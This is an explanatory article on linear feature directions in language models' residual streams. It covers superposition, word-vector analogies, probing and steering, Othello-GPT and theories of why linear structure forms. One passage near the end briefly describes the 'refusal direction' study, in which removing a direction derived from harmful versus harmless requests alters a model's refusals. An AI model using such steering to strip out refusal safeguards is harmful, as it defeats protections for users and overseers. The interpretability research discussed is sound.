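# Linear feature directions in the residual stream of language models

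## What is the residual stream, and what is a direction in it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. Nearly all of today's models are transformers, which represent text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and pass them through a stack of layers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers mean. Much of their work rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or sadness, as a direction in the space of its activations. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) name two uses for such a direction in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*. The first is measurement, such as using a direction for grammatical number to tell from the activations whether a sentence has a singular or a plural subject. The second is intervention,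 where pushing the activations along the same direction should move the model from "is" towards "are".

### One token's path through a transformer

Given the text "The cat sat on the", a language model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table that holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the vocabulary. This first vector is the token's embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) says that it has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

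The vector for the last "the" then passes through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer (also known as an MLP layer). Neither layer replaces the vector. Each one computes a new vector of the same length and adds it on, so that after L blocks the model holds

x_L = x_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

where x_0 is the embedding, a_1 the output of the first attention layer, m_1 the output of the first feed-forward layer, and so on. This running sum is the residual stream, and every token has its own. The word "activation" below means the vector that the model holds at one layer for one token.

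Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies each token's stream by a matrix to get a "value" vector. It then mixes the value vectors of the current and earlier tokens in proportions that depend on how well the tokens match, multiplies the mixture by a second matrix, and adds the result to the current token's stream. The stream of the last "the" can therefore receive information about "cat" and "sat". The feed-forward layer then works on each token's stream separately.

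After the last block, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into one score per vocabulary item. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which gives a probability for each possible next token, ideally a high one for "mat".

Without its blocks, a transformer has only an embedding and an unembedding, and can at best approximate how often each token follows the current one. It can learn that "Obama" often comes after "Barack", but its prediction can't depend on any word before "Barack". The blocks do everything else by adding their outputs to the residual stream, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative.

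The stream also has few entries for the amount of information added to it. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons (the units inside it, explained below) as the stream has entries. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons as there are entries have already added their outputs to the same sum. A later layer that needs one particular piece of information must extract it from that sum.

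### Getting the parts back out of a sum

One can picture a vector of three numbers as an arrow from a fixed starting point in ordinary space. Nobody can picture a vector of ten thousand numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and a direction is a vector of length 1.

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. When one of the vectors is a direction of length 1, the dot product measures how far the other vector extends along it. Multiplying the direction by that amount gives the other vector's projection onto it. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, which are called orthogonal, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

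Now suppose a model with three-number activations has a "cat" direction c = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a "happy" direction h = (−0.8, 0.6, 0). Both have length 1, and their dot product is −0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0, so they are orthogonal. An activation with 2 units of "cat" and 1 unit of "happy" is

a = 2c + h = (1.2, 1.6, 0) + (−0.8, 0.6, 0) = (0.4, 2.2, 0)

None of the three entries is a 2 or a 1. Someone who inspected them one at a time would learn nothing obvious about cats. The dot products, however, recover both amounts exactly:

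a · c = 0.24 + 1.76 + 0 = 2

a · h = −0.32 + 1.32 + 0 = 1

Next, replace the "happy" direction with g = (0, 0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1 but is not orthogonal to c, since c · g = 0.48. The same recipe gives a = 2c + g = (1.2, 2.2, 0.8), and the readings go wrong:

a · c = 0.72 + 1.76 + 0 = 2.48 (the true amount is 2)

a · g = 0 + 1.32 + 0.64 = 1.96 (the true amount is 1)

Each reading contains the right amount plus a leak from the other concept. The leak into "happy" is 2 × 0.48 = 0.96, so an activation with 2 units of "cat" and no happiness in it at all would still show nearly a full unit of "happy". This is interference. For any set of directions, the reading along direction i is

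(amount of i) + the sum, over every other direction j, of (amount of j) × (dot product of i and j)

With two known directions, one could remove the error by solving two equations for two unknowns. This stops working once there are more directions than entries in the vector, because many different combinations of directions then produce the same activation. Three-number vectors also have room for only three mutually orthogonal directions, such as c, h and (0, 0, 1), so a fourth concept's direction must overlap with at least one of them. But the overlap can be small. If the dot product of "cat" and "happy" had been 0.01, the readings would have been 2.01 and 1.02, errors that a model could easily tolerate. Superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions, depends on this tolerance for small errors.

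In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) similarly write a real activation as a constant vector plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by the amount of its feature. This is difficult because researchers don't know the directions in advance.

### Why not just look at single numbers?

A feed-forward layer consists of neurons. Each neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with its own input vector, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The neuron then multiplies its own output vector by the result, and the layer adds the sum of these products to the stream.

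Because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, its output depends on which axes the layer uses. Applying ReLU to the pair (1, −1) gives (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back returns (1, −1). *Paper Review* (2025), a summary of a primer on transformer internals, draws the usual conclusion that these "privileged" axes make features more likely to line up with single neurons, and so make single neurons more likely to mean something on their own.

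A neuron is a natural unit of computation, and some neurons have one clear meaning, but being aligned with an axis does not guarantee this. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

There is no reason in principle to expect individual entries of the residual stream to represent concepts. Layers read from the stream and add to it through matrices, and no nonlinearity acts on the stream itself. Rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would therefore give a model with exactly the same outputs but different numbers in the stream. If the 512th entry represented "cat" before the rotation, it might not represent anything afterwards.

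In practice this is only approximately true. Tim Dettmers had found that certain entries of the stream in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature should instead spread over many entries. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outlier entries out of 1,280. They measured kurtosis, a statistic for how often extreme values occur, which should be 3 if the axes are arbitrary. It was far higher along the stream's original axes, and fell to almost exactly 3 when they measured the same activations along randomly rotated axes.

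The outliers remained when the normalization step before each layer was replaced with a version that does not depend on the choice of axes, so normalization does not seem to cause them. Rotating the trained model barely changed its performance, which counts against rounding errors as the cause. Models that had to apply a random rotation when writing to and reading from the stream learned just as well, and their streams had a kurtosis of about 3, so transformers evidently do not need the outlier entries.

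The main remaining candidate for the cause of the outliers is Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the existing axes as special. Elhage and colleagues did not call this proven. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports the explanation. If a network's parameters are rotated before training and the rotation is undone afterward, plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. The outliers are more of a nuisance than a help in finding concepts. A researcher cannot use these few dozen odd entries to locate "cat" in the stream, and has to consider directions at any angle.

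### Where the idea came from: arithmetic with words

The idea that such directions might carry meaning is older than the transformer. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) examined the word vectors that a recurrent network, an earlier kind of language model, had learned from 320 million words of broadcast news. They noticed that pairs of words in the same relation differ by roughly the same vector. For example, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the step from "king" to "queen", as if the space had a direction for gender. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" therefore gives a vector very close to "queen".

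They tested this with questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" To answer each one, they computed b − a + c from the words' vectors and picked the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. The network had not been given any grammar, but with their best vectors they got 39.6% right on 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?" Guessing would get a small fraction of a percent right.

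*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) gives a reason why vector addition can represent meaning. It starts from counts of which words appear near which. "Solid" is 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio is about 0.085. Ratios like these show what distinguishes two words, and a logarithm turns a ratio into a difference. *GloVe* therefore trains vectors whose dot products match the logarithms of the counts, so that the difference between two word vectors represents the contrast between the words.

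*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument with a model in which each word is a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine. If each attribute multiplies the chance of two words appearing together by its own independent factor, the logarithm of that chance is a sum with one term per attribute. Word vectors built from these logarithms then change by the same amount whenever "feminine" is added, whatever the word's other attributes, so the king and queen analogy holds exactly. Real text doesn't fit this model exactly, but in the paper's tests on Wikipedia, the logarithm also gave better analogies than the raw co-occurrence ratios.

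GloVe reached 75.0% on the standard test of 19,544 analogy questions, but that score doesn't show how much of language works this way. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a larger and more balanced test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), with 99,200 questions on 40 relations. GloVe scored 28.5% on it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the early enthusiasm with the fall from 75% to under 30%. Those two figures come from separately trained sets of GloVe vectors, and if anything they understate the fall, because the vectors that scored 28.5% on BATS had scored 80.4% on the standard test.

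The standard test made the method look better than it was, because over half of its semantic questions concerned countries and their capitals, which work well. On BATS, the method did best on inflections such as plurals and much worse on word-building ("able" to "unable", "argue" to "argument"), synonyms and part-whole relations. Under the attribute picture, one possible reason is that "plural" is an attribute any countable noun can have, whereas it is hard to name an attribute that separates "sofa" from "couch" and also separates every other pair of synonyms.

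The scoring was also flawed, because by convention the three words in the question do not count as possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, lifted that rule and found that in 93% of cases the nearest word was the one the calculation had started from, such as "king" instead of "queen". With the rule back in place, choosing the nearest neighbour of the singular noun, such as "banana", answered 70% of the plural questions without any arithmetic. Some of the reported accuracy therefore came from related words lying close together, which can happen without a shared direction.

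Shared directions do exist, however. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) measured the consistency of the offsets themselves and found it above chance for the real word pairs in BATS, though only weakly so for relations of meaning. Newer vectors show the same split. *Word Embeddings Revisited* (Freestone and Santu, 2024) ran the 2013 method on BATS with ADA-002, an OpenAI embedding model, which scored 76.1% on inflections, 11.5% on facts about the world, 9.7% on relations such as synonymy, and 41.2% overall.

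A low score of this kind shows that a relation is not one constant step, but the vectors may still contain the information. Freestone and Santu tried a different method on Google's PaLM 2 embeddings, one that also trains a classifier to recognise the right kind of answer. Accuracy on facts about the world rose from 11.8% to 40.4%, so the vectors contained information that subtraction had missed.

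## What exactly does the linear representation hypothesis claim?

Researchers use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for several different claims. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the name in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They also found that a large share of the literature assumes the hypothesis in order to justify a method.

Most of this work goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). In its wording, networks represent "features of the input" as "directions in activation space". The paper splits this into two properties. Decomposability means that one can describe an activation in terms of features that make sense independently of each other. Linearity means that each feature has its own direction, W_1 for feature 1 and so on, and that features present in amounts x_1, x_2, … produce the activation

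x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + …

The activation 2c + h in the cat example has this form. Only the step from the amounts to the activation has to be linear. The model may use any amount of nonlinear computation to work out whether a sentence is sarcastic, but under the hypothesis it then stores the answer as an amount along a direction.

This leaves open whether every feature has a direction or only some do, whether one feature can need several directions, whether the model has to use the direction for anything, and what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged the last problem, noting that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features".

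### What counts as a feature?

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and did not commit to any of them. Under the first, a feature is any function of the input, so "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", although it looks like a mixture of two. Under the second, a feature is any property that people understand, which would exclude a chemical structure that AlphaFold, a protein-folding model, had discovered and chemists had not. The paper mostly relies on the third, under which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They admit that this definition is slightly circular.

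In practice, researchers use looser notions of a feature. Some start with a concept that people recognise, such as sentiment, and train a classifier to read it from activations. Others study how a model arrives at its answer and look for the quantities it uses. Still others train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set (its dictionary), and call whatever it returns "features".

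These notions don't always apply to the same things, and *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) gives two examples. The first is a counter, like the one a program keeps when it repeats a step ten times. If a language model had such a counter, the model would be using it, but the counter would match nothing in the text, and one could understand it only by understanding the whole procedure. In the second example, a model represents coloured shapes by adding one of three colour directions to one of three shape directions, six directions in total. A sparse autoencoder with spare capacity might learn nine directions instead, one for each combination, and with enough capacity it could learn one for every example in its data. Smith therefore calls a direction an "atom" and reserves "feature" for whatever the atom stands for.

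Even a convincing label may describe a direction only loosely. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) distinguish specificity, which is how often the concept is present when the SAE feature is active, from sensitivity, which is how often the SAE feature is active when the concept is present. Specificity is easier to check because it only requires reading the texts where the SAE feature is active. To study sensitivity, Anthropic's researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 snippets of text for the concepts used as labels. The labels did not describe the SAE features perfectly, and there was some evidence that several SAE features together cover one broad topic.

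The claim that a direction matches a human-interpretable concept assumes that the model has a separate quantity for the concept and that the amount along the direction rises and falls with it. It also assumes that the direction stands for nothing else, even in texts that nobody has checked. Smith calls the assumption of a single, understandable meaning "monosemanticity" and points out that it is independent of linearity, because a model could store everything as directions and people might still understand few of them. In small models from the open Pythia family, Smith found SAE features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one type of sentence, but many of them looked more specialised than that across a wider range of text.

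### All features, or only some?

Smith also drew the best-known distinction in this debate, between a weak version of the hypothesis, that some or many features are directions, and a strong version, that all or the vast majority are. Smith considers the weak version well supported but the strong version speculative, since finding many directions does not rule out features that are not directions.

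Some plans for AI safety depend on the strong version. If every feature had a direction, one could in principle list them all and check whether any were dangerous. But a list with no dangerous features would prove little about the model's safety if the model also had knowledge that no direction represents. Smith gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that might choose one move over another because a search 200 moves deep turned out better for it, yet may have no internal variable that holds this reason. Smith, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls this a tacit representation. The example shows only that tacit representation is possible, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model.

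Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which is enough to refute the strong version, taken strictly. Lee and colleagues observe that no counterexample can refute the weak version, because its defenders can always reply that the feature in question was not one of the "some". One supporting example is also little evidence about the next. For instance, "gender" can mean the step from "king" to "queen" in one study and a stereotype about nurses in another, and a result found in one model may not hold in its successor.

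### Does "linear" mean "one-dimensional"?

Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that the paper's definition had conflated two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional, so a single number is enough to describe how a feature is present. The second is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which requires the model to combine features by adding their vectors and to make a feature more intense by scaling up its vector.

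For example, suppose a model places the days of the week around a circle. Mentioning Paris adds the same vector whatever the day, and more emphasis on Tuesday moves the activation further from the centre in Tuesday's direction. This representation is linear in the mathematical sense, even though no single direction encodes the day of the week. It would not be linear if moving further in Tuesday's direction changed the day to Wednesday.

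Olah thinks mathematical linearity matters more than whether every feature is one-dimensional. If some features have several dimensions, most interpretability work can continue with small changes. "Tuesday" still has its own direction, and a probe or steering vector for it works as before. If features do not add and scale, Olah says researchers are "back to the drawing board", even on basic questions such as how to think about a network's weights. This is because a matrix acts on each term of a sum separately, so one can follow each feature through the next matrix only when the activation is a sum of features.

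Under Olah's reading, the circle is compatible with the hypothesis. But a circle has infinitely many directions, none of them special, so directions are no longer obviously the basic units of what the model represents. Olah was "not at all confident" that any of these definitions would last.

### Reading a concept and changing it

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three different ideas in the literature and tried to connect them:

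- **Subspace:** the differences between "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman" and all similar pairs lie along one line.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept from the model's activations.
- **Intervention:** adding a vector to the activations changes this concept and leaves others alone.

They define a concept as something that can vary while everything else stays fixed, and identify it by pairs of words that differ only in that concept. Two concepts are "causally separable" if they can vary independently. Gender and language are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. Changing from English to French and changing from English to Russian are not separable concepts.

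The theory concerns the very end of the model, where a vector λ for the text so far meets an unembedding vector γ for each word in the vocabulary. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ · γ). Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and taking the logarithm gives

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ_queen − γ_king)

Suppose that the differences for all such pairs point in the same direction g. Then λ · g measures how strongly the model favours the female word, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. The subspace idea therefore implies the measurement idea.

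Changing one concept without affecting others generally requires a different vector from the one used to read it. Suppose γ vectors have only two entries, the gender direction is g = (1, 0) and the English-to-French direction is f = (0.6, 0.8). Adding g to λ raises the gender reading by g · g = 1, but it also raises the French reading by g · f = 0.6, so the model becomes more likely both to say "queen" and to switch to French. Adding s = (1, −0.75) instead also raises the gender reading by 1, but leaves the French reading unchanged because s · f = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

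Park and colleagues connect the two by measuring angles differently. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A, and every λ by the inverse of A's transpose, leaves each product λ · γ and every probability unchanged, but generally changes the angle between g and f. Training depends only on the probabilities, so the ordinary dot product between two concept directions need not mean anything.

They propose a "causal inner product" instead, which replaces g · f with g · (M f). They choose the matrix M to make causally separable concepts orthogonal, and prove that, under certain conditions, M also turns each reading direction into the matching steering direction. In the example, if M has rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125), then g · (M f) is 0 and M g equals the steering direction s.

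Finding M for a real model requires assuming that whether a random word in the vocabulary is French gives little information about whether it is male or female. This assumption narrows the choice of M but doesn't fully determine it. Park and colleagues choose the simplest option, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors.

They tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, most of them from BATS, the analogy test on which GloVe had done badly. For 26 concepts, the differences between paired words lined up with the average difference for the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, which had also been hard for word vectors. The French-to-Spanish direction separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, but the gender direction did not. Adding enough of the gender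 steering vector changed the model's most likely next word after "Long live the" from "king" to "queen".

Lee and colleagues point out that the framework's proofs apply only to the last layer, while most interpretability work is on earlier layers. The framework also needs pairs of words that differ only in the concept being studied, and such a pair is hard to find for a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge.

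### Aren't random directions orthogonal too?

Under the causal inner product, most pairs of the 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal, as the theory predicts. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that we should expect this result whether or not the theory is correct. They were mainly criticizing a follow-up paper on categories and hierarchies, such as animals and mammals, but their objection also applies here.

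Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around 1/√d, or about 0.016 in LLaMA-2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions. The causal inner product pushes vectors further toward orthogonality because the inverse covariance matrix "whitens" the space, rescaling the cloud of word vectors until it is equally wide in every direction. Golechha and colleagues show that this makes almost everything nearly orthogonal, whether or not the concepts are separable, and they obtained similar results from random data.

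Park and colleagues found overlaps where they expected them, such as among ten verb-related concepts. But some of this overlap could arise by chance. The steps from "run" to "runs" and from "run" to "running" both subtract the vector for "run", which alone gives them a cosine of about 0.5 even if the three vectors are random and equally long. This does not explain as easily why capitalization overlapped with every language pair except French and Spanish, which have similar capitalization rules.

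Near-orthogonality is therefore weak evidence that a model has organised its concepts, and reports of it should always include a comparison to random directions. The same caution applies to *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which found language concepts largely separable under the same kind of inner product, across 28 language contrasts in three multilingual models. The other results from LLaMA-2 do not depend on orthogonality. If the concept directions were random, the step from "king" to "queen" would not be parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", and adding one of these directions would not reliably turn "king" into "queen".

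### Othello-GPT: the same activations, linear or not

A small model trained on the board game Othello shows how much the choice of feature matters. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model learned to predict the next move, with each move written as one of 60 tokens, such as "A4". It was given no information about the rules or the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

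The model could not simply have memorised the games. Li and colleagues trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which excludes a quarter of all possible games. This copy still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

To find out whether the model represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, only somewhat better than the same probes on an untrained network. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

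Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the question. They asked whether each square was empty, held a disc of the player about to move ("mine") or held a disc of the opponent ("yours"). The model was the same and so were the activations, but now linear probes were almost perfect:

| Probe | What it predicts for each square | Accuracy, worst to best layer |
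|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white or empty | 62.2% to 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white or empty | 63.4% to 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours or empty | 90.9% to 99.6% |

Always guessing a square's most common state at that point in the game gives 61.8% accuracy, so the linear probes for colour had learned rather little.

The gap arises because a disc's colour is a nonlinear function of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, both of which the model may well store linearly. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × t is +1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of what the activation contains, and no weighted sum of m and t equals their product. "Mine" and "yours" are also the more useful categories for the model, because the rules are the same for both players.

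One might be able to defend the hypothesis against any failed probe by redefining the feature. Nanda and colleagues raise this worry with an example from physics. Newton's law of gravity uses the square of the distance between two objects. If a model has a neuron whose value is that square, one could say that the model represents distance nonlinearly or that it represents squared distance linearly. Elhage and colleagues had similarly conceded that one can see even the nonlinear representations they constructed as linear ones "with more exotic features".

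Other evidence also supports the view that the model itself uses "mine" and "yours". Some of its attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which suggests that the model computes the board in these terms. To flip a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" vector for that square to the residual stream at each layer, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors over 1,000 test positions, against 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues' more complicated method, which repeatedly adjusted the activations using a nonlinear probe, averaged 0.12.

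According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear probes worked about as well at a given depth in smaller versions of this model, and similar edits worked in a model with four layers and one attention head per layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that all of them learned the layout of the board. This is stronger evidence that the models represent the board than that they represent it linearly.

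### A version that can be wrong

Othello-GPT suggests that "Is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not yet a well-defined question. Lee and colleagues propose to ask it only about a stated model, location, feature and set of data. The feature counts as linearly represented if some matrix W and constant vector b make

average over the data of loss(W h(x) + b, f(x)) ≤ ε

where h(x) is the activation for the text x, f(x) is the true value of the feature, the loss measures how wrong the prediction is, and ε is the error one is prepared to accept. For Othello-GPT, the middle layers, random legal games and a tolerance of 5%, the claim is true of mine/yours and false of black/white. Whoever makes such a claim can no longer escape a counterexample by saying that they meant some other feature.

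The tolerance needs as much care as the other choices, including the definition of the feature. If we accepted errors on 30% of squares, the colour probe would also pass, even though it barely beats guessing. A claim of this kind should therefore also state what a trivial guess would score.

Stating the location matters because a result at one layer may not hold at another. The theory of Park and colleagues covers the last layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite a 28-layer model in which probing and steering for properties such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at layer 15, and they list the reason as an open problem.

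Their proposal also separates two claims that the literature often merges. One concerns the formation of a representation: the model turns the text into an activation from which a linear function can recover the feature. The other concerns its use: later layers rely on that representation to produce the output. A probe only tests formation, and testing use requires an intervention. (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, draw a further line between storing a feature linearly and being able to decode it linearly.)

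In Othello-GPT, the board representation passes both tests, but the model does not seem to rely on it for everything. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where probes first got the whole board right with the layer where the residual stream first gave the correct legal moves. From about move 30, halfway through the game, the legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board. With few empty squares left, the model may be able to find legal moves by some shortcut. Yet editing the board representation in these late positions still changed the predictions as intended, reducing the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112. The model may use several methods at once, so evidence that it uses a representation does not rule out other methods.

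### Two kinds of vector that look the same

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a deeper reason to separate evidence about displacements from evidence about probes, which is that the two are different mathematical objects. A displacement, such as the average difference between activations for male and female words, can be added to an activation. A probe converts an activation into a number. Researchers often call both "the direction" for a concept, and a computer stores both as lists of the same length.

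The difference shows when we describe the same activations in new coordinates. Suppose a displacement v and a probe w are both (1, 1), so their cosine similarity is 1 and the probe's output on the displacement is w · v = 2. If we double the first entry of every activation, the displacement becomes (2, 1), because it is a difference between activations. To keep the probe's outputs the same, we must halve its first weight, which makes it (0.5, 1). Its output on the displacement is still 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2, but the cosine similarity has fallen to 0.8. The model's information hasn't changed, so the original similarity of 1 was partly a result of the coordinates.

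If a matrix A transforms the activations, it also transforms displacements, while probes transform by the inverse of A's transpose. The two rules agree when A is a rotation, so how much the distinction matters depends on which changes of coordinates count as merely redescribing the same activations. Yao and colleagues accept that comparing a probe with a steering vector by cosine can make sense if one allows only rotations and uniform rescaling, but they object that researchers rarely state this assumption. There is some reason for the restriction in the residual stream, because the normalization step before each layer divides by the vector's length, which a rotation preserves and an uneven stretch does not.

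On this view, Park's and Golechha's groups disagree about which inner product justifies calling two concepts orthogonal. The same issue can arise within a single study. Yao and colleagues discuss a well-known result on refusal, in which researchers averaged the difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests. The researchers added the resulting vector to activations, an intervention that depends on the vector's length, and separately removed the component along its direction, which does not. Both interventions worked, and the study presented them as evidence for one "refusal direction", although they test two different claims.

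Nanda and colleagues took the vectors their probe used to read Othello-GPT's residual stream and added them to the stream to intervene on the model. The probe's 99% accuracy did not guarantee that this would work, but the fall in errors from 2.72 to 0.10 is evidence that it did.

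## Why would a network store concepts as directions, and how many fit?

Training produced the directions for "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT without anyone designing them. One explanation is that the next layer can most easily use information stored as a direction.

### What the next layer can read

If earlier layers have stored "this text is in French" as a direction, a neuron whose input vector points the same way responds directly to French text. The colour of an Othello disc, by contrast, is a product of two stored amounts, which no single neuron can compute. Several neurons in one layer would have to compute the colour before the next layer could use it.

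Elhage and colleagues make this argument in *Toy Models of Superposition* and give two others. First, a neuron that detects a pattern adds its output vector to the stream in proportion to how well the input matches the pattern, so a layer's output is already a sum of directions in varying amounts. Second, directions should help a network generalise. Once a layer has learned to respond to the French direction, it will respond in the same way to any text with that component, even text unlike anything in training.

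These arguments are about efficiency, so they allow exceptions. The paper constructs a nonlinear representation that a network can read, but only with more than one layer. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) goes further and argues that directions with the same meaning in every context are necessary wherever parts of a model communicate through linear maps. This kind of argument covers only information that one part of the model needs to pass to another in a single step.

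### Does next-token training favour directions?

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) look for the cause of linear structure in the training objective and conclude that the structure does not depend on a particular architecture. They treat each word as a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or female. The text so far settles some of the next word's concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not whether it is "king" or "queen". As in the theory of Park and colleagues, the probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ · γ), where λ is the vector for the text and γ is the vector for the word.

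Their first result concerns texts that leave gender open. Suppose that the odds of a female word against its male partner are the same in all of these texts and for all pairs of words. Then every such text has a vector λ with

λ · (γ_queen − γ_king) = λ · (γ_woman − γ_man) = log [P(female) / P(male)]

If two steps have the same dot product with each of these vectors, they must be identical within the space the vectors span. This argument resembles the older explanations of word arithmetic and needs a similarly strict condition. The condition holds if the concepts are independent, but in real text the odds of a female word vary with the subject.

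The second result doesn't need that condition and applies to texts that make the gender clear. After "She rules the kingdom, so she is its", the probability of "king" should be almost zero. The model can only approach zero by making λ · (γ_queen − γ_king) ever larger, and many directions for the step γ_queen − γ_king would achieve that. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the vectors a little in whichever way reduces the error fastest. Earlier work showed that, on this kind of problem, gradient descent converges on the direction that separates the two groups of texts by the widest margin. That direction depends on the texts, not on the pair of words, so the steps from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" converge on the same direction and their cosine similarity approaches 1.

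Jiang and colleagues prove this for a simplified part of the training problem in which the text vectors stay fixed. If training changes both the text and word vectors, and they start out orthogonal and equally long, the difference between the vectors for "female" and "male" texts also lines up with the difference between the word vectors.

In simulations with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them, steps for the same concept had average cosine similarities of 0.97 or more. The evidence from a real model, LLaMA-2, is weaker. The average difference between its text vectors for the same sentences in French and Spanish aligned better with the French-to-Spanish direction for words than with the directions for unrelated concepts, but less closely than in the simulations.

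### Linear relations form for common facts

Some relations are much more linear than others, which is puzzling if training favours linear structure in general. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) connects the difference to how often facts appear in the training data.

They studied relations such as the one between musicians and their instruments. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model should predict "trumpet". For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate a matrix W and a constant vector b such that

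(last-layer vector that predicts "trumpet") ≈ W × (middle-layer vector for "Miles Davis") + b

This sense of "linear" is looser than requiring a single direction. The matrix can rotate and stretch its input, so a relation can pass this test without being a constant offset like the one from "king" to "queen".

The researchers tested whether the map captures what the model does by using it to edit the vector for "Miles Davis", with the aim of making the model predict "guitar" instead. The relation's causality score is the share of such edits that worked. They then counted how often the two halves of each fact appeared together in the training data of three open models. For the two OLMo models, this meant searching about 2 trillion tokens.

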